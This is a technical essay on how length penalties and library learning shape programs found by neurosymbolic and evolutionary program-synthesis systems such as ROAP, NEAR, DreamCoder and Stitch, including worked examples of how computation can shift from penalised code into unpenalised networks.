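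Ellis puts the problem more strongly in the 2023 slides, saying that overparameterised search converges to "long, bloated, overfit programs". Overfitting is a worse fault than clutter because an overfit program matches its training examples but fails on new ones.

### The penalty and how to compute it

ROAP expresses the penalty as a *prior*, which assigns a probability to each program before any data come in:

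*p*(*z*) ∝ exp(−λ × length(*z*))

Each extra unit of length multiplies the probability of program *z* by e^(−λ), so a larger λ means a stronger preference for short programs. Training works with the logarithm of this probability, which turns the exponential into a flat charge per unit. In effect, ROAP minimises

prediction error + λ × length(*z*)

Measuring the length of an ordinary program is just counting. During training, however, a ROAP program is a blend of many programs, and its length has to change smoothly as the weights change, or gradient descent can't reduce it. Tang and Ellis write that one can compute the length recursively, in much the same way as the program runs. Ellis calls the result "softly penalized expected program length". The 2022 paper does not print the formula, so the version below is a reconstruction from these descriptions. It uses the same weight tables as the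 formula for running a program:

```
Len(l) = 1                                   if l ≤ V
Len(l) = A + (1 - zO[l,noop]) × (1 + B)      if l > V

    A  = sum over a < l of  zL[l,a] × Len(a)
    B  = sum over b < l of  zR[l,b] × Len(b)
```

A symbol has length 1. A line that adds, subtracts or multiplies has length 1 plus the lengths of its two arguments. A line that only copies has the length of what it copies, though this part of the rule is a guess. Under this rule, formulas with zero, one, two and three operators have lengths 1, 3, 5 and 7, which are the lengths Tang and Ellis list for their target formulas.

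To see the penalty at work, take the three-line program above and leave its last line undecided. The three symbols fill lines 1 to 3, so the program occupies lines 4 to 6. The last line has weight *w* on subtraction and 1 − *w* on copying. Its left argument has weight *w* on line 5 and 1 − *w* on line 4, and its right argument is *s*₃. With *w* = 1 this is the bloated program, and with *w* = 0 it simply copies *s*₁ + *s*₂ from line 4. The lengths are:

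```
Len(4) = 1 + 1 + 1 = 3
Len(5) = 1 + 3 + 1 = 5
A      = (1 - w) × 3 + w × 5 = 3 + 2w
B      = 1
Len(6) = (3 + 2w) + w × (1 + 1) = 3 + 4w
```

The length falls steadily from 7 at *w* = 1 to 3 at *w* = 0, but the output doesn't change. The left argument is *s*₁ + *s*₂ + *w* × *s*₃, and the line subtracts *w* × *s*₃, leaving *s*₁ + *s*₂ for any *w*. The prediction error is zero throughout, so gradient descent on that error alone would not change *w*. The length penalty adds a slope of 4λ towards the short program, so even a tiny λ is enough to move *w* towards 0.

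Under this formula, a relaxed program's length is exactly the average of the lengths of the programs it mixes, although its output is generally not the average of their outputs. For example, at *w* = 0.5 the last line mixes four programs of lengths 3, 5, 5 and 7 equally, and the formula gives 5.

Oddly, the formula counts a line again every time another line uses it. A program that computes `t1 = s1 + s2` and then `t1 × t1` has two lines, but its length is 7, because the formula written out in full is (*s*₁ + *s*₂) × (*s*₁ + *s*₂). This penalty therefore discourages reusing intermediate results, whereas a penalty on the number of lines would encourage it. The choice between the two matters for anyone who wants readable code.

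### What the penalty did in ROAP

Tang and Ellis trained for 20 epochs, or passes through the data. They left the length penalty off for the first ten and then set its weight, λ, to 0.0002. They describe the penalty's effect in three situations.

With a length penalty, the average program length fell from 21.6 to 9.6 in a run that had already learned good symbols, and the number of programs recovered rose from 431 to 455 out of 500. In a failing run, the number recovered rose from 4 to 412, and the symbol error fell from 1.23 to 0.066. Another failing run still failed.

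The fall in length is good evidence that the first run's programs contained a lot of code that did little. If the penalty used the same units as the reported lengths, cutting 12 units reduced the penalty by only 0.0024. By the paper's formulas, that would offset an increase in squared error of at most 0.5% of the variance of a task's outputs, so the removed code can't have been contributing much.

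Ellis's word "overfit" also doesn't describe this run very well. Before the penalty started, 431 of its programs already gave the right outputs on the true symbols, so most of them were correct but cluttered. Each task had a million training examples, which leaves little room for overfitting, though the risk would be much greater with a few dozen.

The rise from 431 to 455 is weaker evidence that the penalty helps. Tang and Ellis compare the run before and after adding the penalty, but report no run that trained for all 20 epochs without it. Ten more epochs without it might also have recovered 24 more programs. They also changed a random sampling setting at epoch 15. Extra time is a less convincing explanation for the jump from 4 to 412, since that run had achieved almost nothing in its first ten epochs. But a builder can't estimate from one rescue and one failure how often the penalty will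 rescue a run.

Tang and Ellis explain why penalising program length improves the symbols only by saying that it provides more of a "programmatic prior". One possible mechanism is that long programs can compensate for badly scaled symbols. Suppose the network reads every picture at half its true value. For a task whose answer is simply *s*₁, the program *s*₁ + *s*₁ then gives the right output. Training could gradually remove the second term while the network's readings rose to match, with no error on that task at any point, and the penalty favours this change because it shortens the program.

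The rescue is only partial, despite the 412 programs. The symbol error of 0.066 is still above the 0.05 limit that Tang and Ellis set for a successful run, and only 20% below the error from always answering 0.55. The program score doesn't reflect this error because it uses the true symbols. For example, a network that read nine of the ten classes perfectly and got the tenth wrong by 0.8 would have a symbol error of 0.064. Most of the formulas in the rescued run are right, but they could still give badly wrong answers when applied to the network's symbols.

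### Whether 9.6 is short

The penalty removed a lot of bloat, but the programs, with an average length of 9.6, were still longer than necessary. How much longer depends on the unit of length, which Tang and Ellis do not give in their graph of program length during training. The target formulas have at most three operators, and their lengths of 1, 3, 5 and 7 count operators and variables together. The percentages reported for each length fit a split of 3, 19, 118 and 360 tasks, which makes the average target length 6.3. If the graph uses the same unit, the penalised programs are about one and a half times as long as necessary. If it uses lines of code, the targets need about 2.7 lines on average, and the programs are between three and four times as long as necessary.

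On their poster, Tang and Ellis list improved interpretability as an effect of the length penalty. They infer this from the shorter programs and did not test it with readers.

A program that is already correct can also be simplified more easily, without a penalty during training. ROAP's operations can only produce polynomials, and ordinary algebra software can put any polynomial into a standard form. It would immediately reduce the three-line example to *s*₁ + *s*₂. Tang and Ellis don't make this comparison. In their setting, the stronger reason for the penalty is that it may help runs that would otherwise fail. The penalty is more useful for simplifying code in languages with loops and conditions, because no tool can find the shortest equivalent of every program in those languages.

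### When to start and how strong to make it

Early in training, while the symbols are still noise, programs would differ mainly in their length penalty, so training would shrink them towards a single symbol before any of them became useful. The penalty would also remove the spare lines that the search needs. That is probably why Tang and Ellis waited until halfway through training, although they report no other starting times. A builder could instead wait until the output error levels off, since the tenth epoch has no special meaning on another dataset. The failing runs show that the error can level off without good symbols, but a penalty can do less harm by then.

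The right penalty strength depends on how the system measures error, so 0.0002 may not suit a system that measures it differently. According to the paper's formulas, ROAP divides the squared error by twice the variance of the task's outputs. One unit of length is therefore penalised as much as a squared error equal to 0.04% of that variance.

In a task whose target is *s*₁ + *s*₂, with symbols between 0.1 and 1.0, dropping *s*₂ makes the program two units shorter. This lowers the length penalty by 0.0004 but raises the error term by about 1.17. Dropping *s*₂ would reduce the total loss only if λ were above 0.58, nearly 3,000 times the value in ROAP. A builder could therefore raise λ a long way on this task once the symbols are right. λ has to stay much lower while the symbols are still poor, because a correct operation on bad symbols barely reduces the error, so even a weak penalty can remove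 it.

As λ increases, the result can change abruptly. Suppose a search has found four programs for a task, and it picks the one with the lowest sum of error and penalty. These are invented figures:

| Program | Length | Error | Sum, λ = 0.001 | Sum, λ = 0.02 | Sum, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.30 | 0.301 | 0.32 | **0.40** |
| B | 3 | 0.20 | 0.203 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| C | 5 | 0.02 | 0.025 | **0.12** | 0.52 |
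| D | 7 | 0.01 | **0.017** | 0.15 | 0.71 |

The weakest penalty selects D. At λ = 0.005 the choice switches to C, which is two units shorter and almost as accurate. The choice stays at C until λ reaches 0.07, when it switches to A and the error rises from 0.02 to 0.30. In a real system, too strong a penalty would have a similar effect: programs on many tasks would shrink to one or two symbols and the error would rise sharply. The error may not rise, though, if the network can compute what the program no longer does.

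Program B is not selected at any value of λ, because it beats A only when λ is below 0.05 and C only when λ is above 0.09. Adjusting λ therefore can't produce a program of length 3 for this task, even though B is the most accurate program of that length.

### How genetic programming controls bloat

Genetic programming keeps a population of programs, selects the better ones, and makes new programs by swapping parts between them or changing parts at random. A common use is *symbolic regression*, the search for a formula that fits a set of data. The programs are discrete throughout, so the penalty can use their actual length rather than an expected length. It works by changing which programs survive.

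The basic method is *parsimony pressure*, which subtracts a multiple of a program's size from its score. *A Survey on Techniques of Improving Generalization Ability of Genetic Programming Solutions* (2012) credits the method to John Koza and stresses that the choice of multiple, called the parsimony coefficient, matters a great deal. A constant coefficient only partly controls average program size over a run. Covariant parsimony pressure instead resets the coefficient during the run according to how closely size and score vary together in the current population, and the survey reports that this controls average size tightly. ROAP's λ changes only once, from zero to 0.0002, so it is close to the constant version.

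*LLM-Meta-SR* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviews several other methods, which avoid adding size and accuracy together. Lexicographic parsimony pressure uses size only to break ties, so it never gives up accuracy for brevity. It would choose the short version in the three-line example, because both versions have identical outputs. Exact ties are rare when scores are decimal numbers, so one variant compared in *Improving Generalization Ability of Genetic Programming* (2013) groups similar scores into buckets and treats programs in the same bucket as tied. Double tournament selection holds one contest on score and then a second on size among the winners. Zhang and colleagues report that it outperformed alternatives on benchmarks that included symbolic regression.

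Pareto tournament selection draws a random group of programs and keeps every one that no other program in the group beats on both size and accuracy. All four programs in the table would survive, including B. Plotted together, the surviving programs form an *accuracy-complexity trade-off curve*, which lets a person choose after the search instead of fixing λ before it. Going from D to C raises the error by 0.01, and going from C to B raises it by 0.18, so most people would stop at C. For someone who wants readable code, the curve is more useful than a single program chosen by a λ whose effect is hard to guess. For a system like ROAP, however, each point on the curve may need its own training run, and most runs fail.

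Theory also gives a reason to expect shorter formulas to hold up better on new data. *On the Generalization Bounds of Symbolic Regression with Genetic Programming* (2026) derives a limit on how much worse a formula can do on new data than on its training data. One term in the limit is the logarithm of the number of tree structures the size budget allows, where a tree is a formula drawn as branching operations. Bloat corresponds to a larger budget and a looser limit, and parsimony pressure to the opposite.

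A penalty proportional to length roughly matches the theory. With three operations and three variables, each extra operator multiplies the number of possible formulas by a factor that approaches 36, so the logarithm of that number grows by a nearly constant amount per operator. But the theory limits only the worst case, and a long formula may still generalise perfectly well, as most of ROAP's did before the penalty started.

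### Length control when a language model writes the code

Many recent systems keep the evolutionary loop but have a large language model write the new programs. The evidence is mixed on whether this reduces bloat. It might, because a language model has seen a lot of tidy code and doesn't splice programs together at random. But *Code Evolution Graphs* (van Stein and Kotthoff, 2025) found, on three classes of benchmark problem, that language models tend to write more complex code as the prompting continues, and that the extra complexity sometimes makes the resulting algorithm worse.

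Zhang and colleagues saw the same tendency in their system, which evolves the part of a symbolic regression program that selects which formulas to breed from. Without a control on length, the language model's code accumulated redundant or non-functional logic. They report that this slows the search and can make performance stagnate, and that bloat control improved the search and the interpretability of the code.

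Programs do not always bloat heavily, though. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs of four such systems, each run with 100 rounds of search. On mathematical tasks, the best program in the median run was 1.33 times as long as the starting program. On competitive programming tasks, where the starting programs were already large, the length hardly changed. These figures cover only the best program in each run, so they leave out bloated programs that never won. In the median run, only six edits separated the final program from the starting one on the mathematical tasks, and four on the programming tasks, so bloat had few chances to accumulate.

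The same runs show why lines of code are an incomplete measure. On the mathematical tasks, the number of numerical constants grew by a factor of 1.70, much more than the number of lines. A reader has to make sense of each constant, but a penalty on lines doesn't count them. Pelleriti and colleagues also found that about 30% of the lines added during search were exact copies of lines the system had deleted earlier. They don't say how many of these lines were useful, but the effect of a single round of pruning may not last if the model can add the same code again.

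The simplest way to limit program length is to ask for short code. In *Evolutionary Search for Automated Design of Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2026), which evolves methods for estimating how uncertain a model is, the prompt included the instruction "Use up to 3 features." The model gpt-oss-120B followed it consistently, but methods evolved with Claude generalised better. Following a limit on complexity therefore didn't guarantee better generalisation, though the two models differ in too many other ways for this to show that complexity helped. The paper conjectures that a language model's prior knowledge, together with selection among discrete programs, already discourages overfitting. If so, the main reason to ask for short code is that it is easier to read.

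A more reliable control is to simplify each program with ordinary software before it goes back into the population. *DiSciPLE* (Mall, Phoo and colleagues, 2025) does this in a system similar to the ones with symbol grounders. A language model writes Python programs that estimate quantities such as population density by calling a pre-trained network to find things in satellite images. Each program returns a list of features, and a linear regression combines them in a weighted sum. Mall and colleagues found that repeated recombination and mutation produced large programs with many redundant parts.

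The simplifier first represents the program as a graph and removes everything that the return statement doesn't depend on, repeating until nothing more can be removed. This can't change the output. It then drops every feature whose weight in the regression is less than 5% of the largest weight, along with the code used only by those features.

The second step can change the output, and it relies on the features having similar scales. A distance in metres gets a weight a thousand times smaller than the same distance in kilometres, although it contributes as much to the prediction. The first step would leave the three-line program for *s*₁ + *s*₂ unchanged, because the program's output depends on every line.

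## What happens when only the code is charged for length

ROAP's length penalty, like every other length control described so far, counts only the code. The 18-layer network that processes the pictures adds nothing to the penalty, however much it computes. A system that trains the network and the program together can therefore shorten the program by moving part of the calculation into the network. This lowers the penalty without changing the outputs, but a reader learns less from the code because some of the steps are now in the network, which nobody can read.

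Ellis shows the extreme case in the 2023 slides. The program is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged, and the network computes the whole answer. Ellis uses this as a reason to train on many tasks at once and doesn't connect it with the length penalty, but a penalty on code alone would favour this program. Of the many programs that fit the data, it has the lowest penalty because no program is shorter.

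### Doubled symbols

Suppose a system's only task is to output twice the hidden number of the first picture. If the network outputs the true numbers, the program is `s1 + s1`, which has length 3 under the counting rule used for ROAP. If the network instead doubles every number, outputting 0.6 for a picture whose true number is 0.3, then the program `s1` gives the right answer on every example and has length 1. Neither solution makes any errors, so they differ only in their length penalty, which at ROAP's λ of 0.0002 is 0.0004 lower for the doubled version. Someone who reads that program will conclude that the answer is the hidden number of the first picture, which is wrong by a factor of two.

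A second task that shares the network, with target *s*₁ × *s*₂, can rule this out. For pictures worth 0.3 and 0.5, the right answer is 0.15, but the doubled symbols are 0.6 and 1.0, and their product is 0.6. The program would have to divide by 4 to correct this, but ROAP's language has neither division nor constants.

Some other wrong scales do fit both tasks. In this table, *t* stands for the network's output and *s* for the true number:

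| Network's output | Program for 2*s*₁ | Program for *s*₁ × *s*₂ | Total length |
|---|---|---|---|
| *t* = 2*s* | `t1` | none | – |
| *t* = *s* | `t1 + t1` | `t1 × t2` | 6 |
| *t* = −*s* | `t1 - t1 - t1 - t1` | `t1 × t2` | 10 |
| *t* = *s*/2 | `t1 + t1 + t1 + t1` | `(t1 + t1) × (t2 + t2)` | 14 |

Among the scales that fit, the correct one has the shortest programs. The length penalty therefore favours the right symbols when there are two tasks, although it favoured wrong ones when there was only one.

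A relaxed program can divide, which creates a loophole during training. Suppose a line takes the product `t1 × t2` as both of its arguments. Copying gives the product and subtraction gives 0, so a line with a weight of 0.25 on copying and 0.75 on subtraction outputs a quarter of the product. This lets doubled symbols fit both tasks while the program stays relaxed.

### Limiting what the network can do

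Two tasks are enough in this example only because the network processes one picture at a time. A network that processed all the pictures together could output 2*s*₁ as its first symbol and *s*₁ × *s*₂ as its second. The two programs would be `s1` and `s2`, each of length 1. ROAP applies its network to each picture separately, so any operation that combines pictures has to be in the program.

The network can still absorb calculations on a single picture. If every task used only the squares of the hidden numbers, the programs would be shortest if the network output those squares. Nothing in the data would show that this was a mistake, and squares might even be the more useful symbols, but a reader who took them for the numbers themselves would be misled. The restriction also prevents the network from using a picture's surroundings to interpret it, so if a smudged digit could be a 1 or a 6,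 something else has to determine which it is.

Training on many tasks limits the network even if it sees everything. With three symbols and 500 tasks, it could pass at most three different answers straight through. This approach requires many tasks that depend on the same symbols, which someone with one dataset and one question doesn't have. According to Ellis's slides, many tasks are only one of several kinds of constraint that could limit the network in this way.

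Neural TerpreT's rule of at most one new untrained network per task stops two networks from merging into one that nobody can separate. The rule alone wouldn't stop a single network from computing the whole answer. In the digit adder, Gaunt and colleagues prevent that by giving the network one image at a time and ten possible outputs, one per digit. The sum of two digits has 19 possible values, so the network couldn't return it even if it received both images. The designer has to know how many symbols there are and arrange the tasks so that each needs at most one new network.

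### What ROAP's results show

Running each program on the true symbols shows whether computation has moved from the code into the network. The program `s1` would fail this check on the doubling task. In ROAP's successful run, slightly more programs passed after the penalty started than before, so with 500 tasks and one picture at a time, the penalty did not cause this shift.

The risk is greatest with a single task, but there is little evidence about that case. Most of Tang and Ellis's single-task runs failed to learn the symbols, as we would expect if the network had taken over the program's work, but a stalled search would explain the failures equally well. Training on one task with several values of λ would test this directly by showing whether the symbols get worse as the programs get shorter, but Tang and Ellis don't report such runs. The objective implies that penalising only the code's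 length can reward moving work into the network, but their results don't show how often this happens in training.

### Charging for the network

The obvious remedy is to charge for the network as well, by minimising the total description length:

*L*(program) + *L*(network) + *L*(data given both)

The last term adds −log₂ *p* bits for each correct output, where *p* is the probability the model gives it, so a more accurate model makes this term smaller.

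The handwritten digit adder, with 10,000 grids and 32 bits per weight, could use any of three models. The first reads single digits and adds them with a program. The second has a wider first layer, takes both images at once and outputs the sum, so its program only has to return the result, which takes perhaps 5 bits. If these two models give every right answer a probability of 0.87, each answer takes 0.2 bits to encode. The third has no network and guesses each sum according to how often it occurs, which takes about 4 bits per answer.

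| Model | Program | Network | Data | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit reader with an adding program | 40 | 8,618,000 | 2,000 | 8,620,000 |
| Network that outputs the sum | 5 | 15,115,000 | 2,000 | 15,117,000 |
| Guessing | 5 | 0 | 40,300 | 40,300 |

If only the program's length counts, the network that outputs the sum beats the digit reader by 35 bits. If the networks' lengths count too, the digit reader wins by about 6.5 million bits, but guessing beats both. Reading the digits saves about 3.8 bits per answer over guessing, so it would take more than two million grids to offset the network's length, whereas Gaunt and colleagues' system could learn such a task from a few thousand.

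A penalty of 32 bits per weight is therefore far too high for this problem. Storing the weights less precisely reduces it, and so does sharing the network among tasks, since each of 500 tasks would then account for only about 17,000 bits. A builder could also exclude a pre-trained network from the penalty and freeze its weights, so that training can't store anything in them.

Even a well-chosen penalty would not prevent the doubled symbols. Doubling the weights of a network's last layer doubles its output and takes no extra bits in the usual number format. With one task, `s1` therefore still has a shorter total description length than `s1 + s1`. That length measures how much the network contains, but not whether the symbols have their intended meanings.

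### Networks small enough to charge for

In 2022, Nur Lan and colleagues trained recurrent networks to minimise the size of the network plus the size of the data given the network, both in bits. This is the *minimum description length* (MDL) principle. The networks learned several artificial languages perfectly. A follow-up paper, *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025), compared MDL with the usual ways of keeping networks simple.

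Abudy and colleagues write each weight as a fraction and count the bits in its sign, numerator and denominator. The weight 0.02234 is smaller than 0.1 but takes more bits, because it is 1117/50,000 rather than 1/10. The usual penalties, L1 and L2, depend on a weight's absolute size and its square respectively, so they barely penalise a tiny weight with many digits. Abudy and colleagues point out that such weights can "smuggle" information. In principle, a network could store its entire training text in the digits of one weight.

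Their networks predict the next symbol in strings from simple languages, such as a run of *a*s followed by the same number of *b*s. For each language, they put a network that solves the task perfectly into a population of random ones. A genetic algorithm then altered the networks and kept those that scored well. With a suitable objective, the search should keep the perfect network or find one as good. The table gives the size of the winning network and, in brackets, how far its test score was from the theoretical optimum.

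| Language | Perfect network | Winner under MDL | Winner under L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of *a*s and *b*s | 139 bits | 139 bits (0.1%) | 600 bits (11.4%) |
| Nested brackets, one type | 113 bits | 113 bits (0.1%) | 1,140 bits (10.7%) |
| Nested brackets, two types | 579 bits | 327 bits (2.0%) | 2,248 bits (21.3%) |
| Fragment of English | 870 bits | 414 bits (2.0%) | 1,330 bits (21.0%) |

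A 139-bit network is not much bigger than a 40-bit program, so at this scale an objective could sensibly weigh one against the other. But MDL did not always keep a perfect solution. With two types of bracket, the selected network was 252 bits shorter than the perfect one and needed only 9 more bits to encode the training data, although it predicted new strings slightly worse. In the English fragment, the selected network gave zero probability to a word that can occur. When data are scarce, the model with the shortest total description may leave out part of the rule.

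Abudy and colleagues also started ordinary gradient descent from perfect weights, with L1, L2 or no penalty. On the language of *a*s and *b*s, the weights grew from 274 bits to between 5,500 and 5,900, while the test score stayed within 0.5% of the optimum. So the length of a network's weights can grow twentyfold with almost no visible effect on its outputs. This doesn't show computation moving out of a program, because these models have no program, and many of the extra digits may do nothing.

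Gradient descent can't minimise the bit count, because the count jumps when a weight changes slightly. The genetic algorithm that replaced it used 252 processor cores for up to 48 hours per run, on networks far too small to process photographs.

### Charging for lost distinctions

*Making sense of raw input* (Evans, Bošnjak and colleagues, 2021) extends the Apperception Engine to images. The engine receives a sequence of raw inputs, with no outputs to predict, and searches for a theory, made up of initial facts and rules, that explains how the inputs change. A binary network, whose weights are all 0 or 1, sorts the inputs into classes, and a solver finds the weights and the theory together.

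The length penalty is one bit for each atom in the theory, where an atom is a basic statement such as "the sensor is in state *p*". The network's weights add nothing to the penalty, because Evans and colleagues treat all settings of them as equally likely. Without outputs to match, the network can shorten the theory by putting every input into the same class, so that nothing ever seems to change and the theory has nothing to explain.

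To prevent this, the objective also includes the number of bits needed to identify each input within its class. In the paper's example, the hidden sequence is *ababab*. Each *a* appears as 00 or 01 and each *b* as 10 or 11.

| Interpretation | Theory | Inputs | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes that alternate | 5 | 6 × log₂ 2 = 6 | 11 |
| One class that never changes | 1 | 6 × log₂ 4 = 12 | 13 |

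Each further input adds one bit to the first total and two to the second, so longer sequences increasingly favour the correct interpretation. With only four inputs, the totals would tie at 9 bits.

The lazy solution also turned up in experiments. Evans and colleagues gave the system strings of bits without specifying how long each symbol was or how many symbols there were. When the system tried a length of two bits for symbols that were three bits long, it put every chunk into one class and produced the theory that nothing changes. The correct interpretation scored better. Across six such sequences, interpretations that scored well reliably predicted the rest of the sequence. This is direct evidence that a free network can leave the code trivially short, and that a suitable penalty can reject the result. Evans and colleagues also mention that retraining a digit network for a neural baseline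 led to degenerate solutions, but they give no figures.

The network processes one part of an image at a time, so the theory has to supply the context. In one sequence of handwritten digits, a pre-trained network rated an unclear image as more likely a 6 than a 1. The system still read it as a 1, because no comparably simple theory of the whole sequence allowed a 6.

The system's best result on Sokoban, a game in which a man pushes blocks around a grid, was a set of twelve rules learned from 17 noisy images and the moves between them. These rules are correct for grids of any size with any number of blocks. Only three of ten recorded games produced rules that predicted the remaining moves perfectly, and only one of those three sets of rules was correct in general. Each search had 48 hours for images of 20 by 20 black-and-white pixels, and the designers supplied the positions of the grid cells.

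### Keeping the free parts small

*Learning Differentiable Programs with Admissible Neural Heuristics* (Shah, Zhan and colleagues, 2020) introduced NEAR, the system that produced the mouse "sniff" program. NEAR builds a program from the top down, applying one grammar rule at a time. To evaluate an unfinished program, it fills the gaps with neural networks and trains them. A large enough network can imitate almost any code that might go in a gap, so the error after training is an optimistic estimate of the error a finished program could achieve. NEAR uses these estimates to choose which program to extend next, and the finished program contains none of the networks used to fill gaps.

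Each grammar rule has a cost, and a program's *structural cost* is the sum of the costs of the rules used to build it. NEAR minimises structural cost plus prediction error. The numbers inside the program don't add to its structural cost, so a function such as `DistAffine` would have the same cost with two constants or two hundred.

The choice of functions limits what the unpenalised part can do. Shah and colleagues allowed only affine functions, which compute a weighted sum of measurements and add a constant, to keep programs interpretable. An affine function can absorb additions and changes of scale, but not conditions or products of two measurements. They note that the library could include other kinds of function. If one were a large network, a program that only called it would have almost the lowest possible structural cost, as in Ellis's identity case.

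Shah and colleagues also multiplied the structural cost by a factor λ and varied λ. They measured performance with the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect classifier. At λ = 1, NEAR found a "sniff" program of depth 8 that scored 0.46, close to a recurrent network's 0.48. At λ = 8, it found a program of depth 2 that scored 0.22. The shorter program averages a weighted sum of the mice's positions over ten frames. In effect, it reports a sniff when the intruder is near the right side of the cage and both mice are near the bottom. This rule is easy to understand but describes sniffing poorly. Scores on this task have a standard deviation of 0.11 between runs, so the size of the gap between the two programs is uncertain. Programs for basketball data also became shallower and less accurate as λ rose.

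The loss of accuracy suggests that the affine functions could not take over what the deleted code had done. Builders can use accuracy as a rough diagnostic when the code gets shorter. If it falls, the system has lost some of the calculation. If it holds, either the deleted code was redundant or its work has moved into parts that the length penalty doesn't cover, and the builder needs to find out which.

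### Neural modules written in English

Wang, Si and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Interpretable Learners*, argue that ordinary neural modules always make a program harder to interpret. They also object to NEAR's hand-picked set of simple functions, because it depends on experts and may miss something important in the data. In their LLM-Symbolic Programs, each neural module is a large language model with fixed weights and an instruction in plain English. The programming language has only three elements: the input, a call to the model with an instruction, and a switch that chooses a branch according to the model's answer. The resulting program is a decision tree with a written rule at each decision.

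Learning starts at the root with all the training examples. The language model reads labelled examples and summarises them as a rule for telling the classes apart. The system adds a branch for each predicted class, then extends the branch with the most errors, using only the examples that reach it. It keeps several candidate trees so one bad rule doesn't ruin the search.

The model's weights never change, so everything the system learns about the task has to be in the instructions or the tree, and training can't produce doubled symbols by altering the network. But the model has already learned a great deal from its earlier training, and a short instruction such as "name the species" would rely entirely on that. Wang and colleagues avoided this in their benchmark by choosing tasks that models could not solve from the class names alone, such as identifying creatures from Palworld, a video game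 released after most models' training data ended. Models trained since then may well recognise the creatures, and a penalty on instruction length would then favour a short, uninformative instruction.

The model may not follow even a detailed instruction. If a rule says to look for a blue tail, the model may identify the creature by its shape instead. Wang and colleagues claim that the modules are interpretable because their instructions are in English, but this claim is based on the text rather than on a measurement of how the model reaches its answer. Their synthetic tasks are a better check because they replace all meaningful names and values with arbitrary symbols, so the model can't rely on what it already knows about the subject.

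## Shortening code with learned functions, and the problem of naming them

A system can also shorten code by defining a function for operations that recur across a set of programs and replacing each occurrence with a call. Doing this automatically is called *library learning*, and the resulting functions form the library. No steps are lost, and a person can still read the code for each one, unlike steps that have moved into a network. But the reader has to look up the function's code or trust its name, if it has one.

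### When a function pays for itself

A library learner typically minimises the total description length of the library and of every program rewritten to use it:

cost(library) + cost(program 1) + cost(program 2) + …

Without the first term, the system could give every task its own function and reduce every program to a single call.

Bowers, Olausson and colleagues (2022), in *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning*, use three small programs as a running example. In ordinary notation they are:

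```
3 + (2 + 4) × 2
map(3 + 4 × (3 + x), xs)
2 × (3 + x × (2 + 1))
```

The second applies a formula to every item *x* in the list *xs*. If every number, variable, operator and function name counts as one token, and brackets are free, the programs have 7, 9 and 9 tokens, or 25 in total. All three add 3 to a product, so a library learner can define a function for that:

```
f(a, b) = 3 + a × b

f(2 + 4, 2)
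map(f(4, 3 + x), xs)
2 × f(x, 2 + 1)
```

The programs now have 5, 7 and 7 tokens, and the body of the definition has 5, so the total is 24. Each call saves two tokens and the definition adds five, so the function shortens the total only if it is used at least three times. With 100 uses it would save 195 tokens overall.

The drawback is that nobody can work out `f(2 + 4, 2)` without finding the definition of `f`. Looking up one short definition is easy, but the lookups become a burden when a library has dozens of functions that call each other.

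### DreamCoder

*DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that repeats a cycle of three phases. In the wake phase, it searches for programs that solve a set of tasks, starting with those a neural network rates as most likely. In the abstraction phase, it looks for code the solutions share and adds it to the library if that reduces the total description length. In the dreaming phase, it trains the network on a mixture of these solutions and random programs built from the library. The network only guides the search, so the finished programs contain no neural parts.

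The abstraction phase can find shared structure that isn't visible in the code as first written. In one example, DreamCoder had solved two list tasks, doubling every number and subtracting one from every number, using only very basic operations. There are about 10¹⁴ ways to rewrite the two solutions within the limit that Ellis and colleagues set, and DreamCoder represents them all in a data structure with about a million nodes. In some of these rewrites, both programs apply a function to every item of a list. DreamCoder added that shared part, which programmers know as `map`, to its library.

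Later functions build on earlier ones. On list-processing problems, DreamCoder first learned to filter a list, then used that function to find the largest number, then the *n*th largest, and finally used the *n*th-largest function to sort. Its sorting program has five function calls, and Ellis and colleagues read it as "get the *n*th largest number, for *n* = 1, 2, 3" and so on. Written in the original operations, the same program has 32 calls, and they estimate that finding it by brute force would take more than 10⁷² years. On text-editing problems, DreamCoder solved 3.7% before learning and 79.6% afterwards.

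These results are strong evidence that a library helps the search, but Ellis and colleagues rely on their own inspection of the libraries to judge readability. Their five-call sorting program is easier to follow than the 32-call version, partly because they explain it in words such as "filter" and "maximum". DreamCoder doesn't name the functions it creates, so a reader without the explanation would have to trace the *n*th-largest function down through four layers of definitions.

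When DreamCoder fits formulas to curves, it also penalises numerical constants, which many length penalties don't do. It inferred a program with three constants from data generated by a quadratic with three coefficients, and a program with two constants from data generated by 2.3/(*x* − 2.8).

### Finding functions faster

DreamCoder's refactoring takes too much time and memory for large sets of long programs. Bowers and colleagues built a faster tool, Stitch, which constructs the shared function directly, starting with an empty function and filling it in one piece at a time. In the three-program example, the partial function `3 + ?` matches four places, including `3 + x`. After Stitch extends it to `3 + a × b`, it matches only three.

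Adding detail to a partial function cannot create new matches, so no completed version can save more than the total size of the code that the partial function matches. Stitch abandons a partial function once this limit falls below the best saving found so far. The search still finds the best function, except in a rare case that made no difference in any of Bowers and colleagues' preliminary experiments.

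On tasks from the DreamCoder paper, Stitch was 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than DreamCoder's method and used about a hundredth of the memory. It compressed the programs at least as well in four of the five domains. In the fifth, list processing, it sometimes did worse because it can't learn functions like `map` that take other functions as inputs. On eight larger collections of 250 graphics programs each, it made unseen programs 2.6 to 11.6 times shorter, in at most about a minute.

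Stitch compares only the form of code, not its meaning. It would not detect that `2 × 8` and `7 × 2` both double a number, because the 2 is in a different place. Bowers and colleagues showed that a little automatic rewriting beforehand can expose some of these patterns. Without that rewriting, a library may contain several functions that do nearly the same thing, and a reader has to work out whether they differ.

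### Which functions people have words for

The function that saves the most tokens may not match any idea people have. Wong, McCarthy and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying concept libraries from language about object structure*, studied which parts of objects people name. They generated 2,000 drawings and block towers from programs, and asked 465 people to write step-by-step instructions for recreating some of them. They compared the words in these instructions with four libraries for each type of object. The smallest library had only lines or blocks, and each larger one added more complex parts, up to shapes such as a hexagon with a ring of holes inside it.

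The libraries that best predicted people's words were generally the intermediate ones, with parts such as wheels and windows. For most types of object, these libraries also had the lowest total when the number of functions in the library was added to the average program length.

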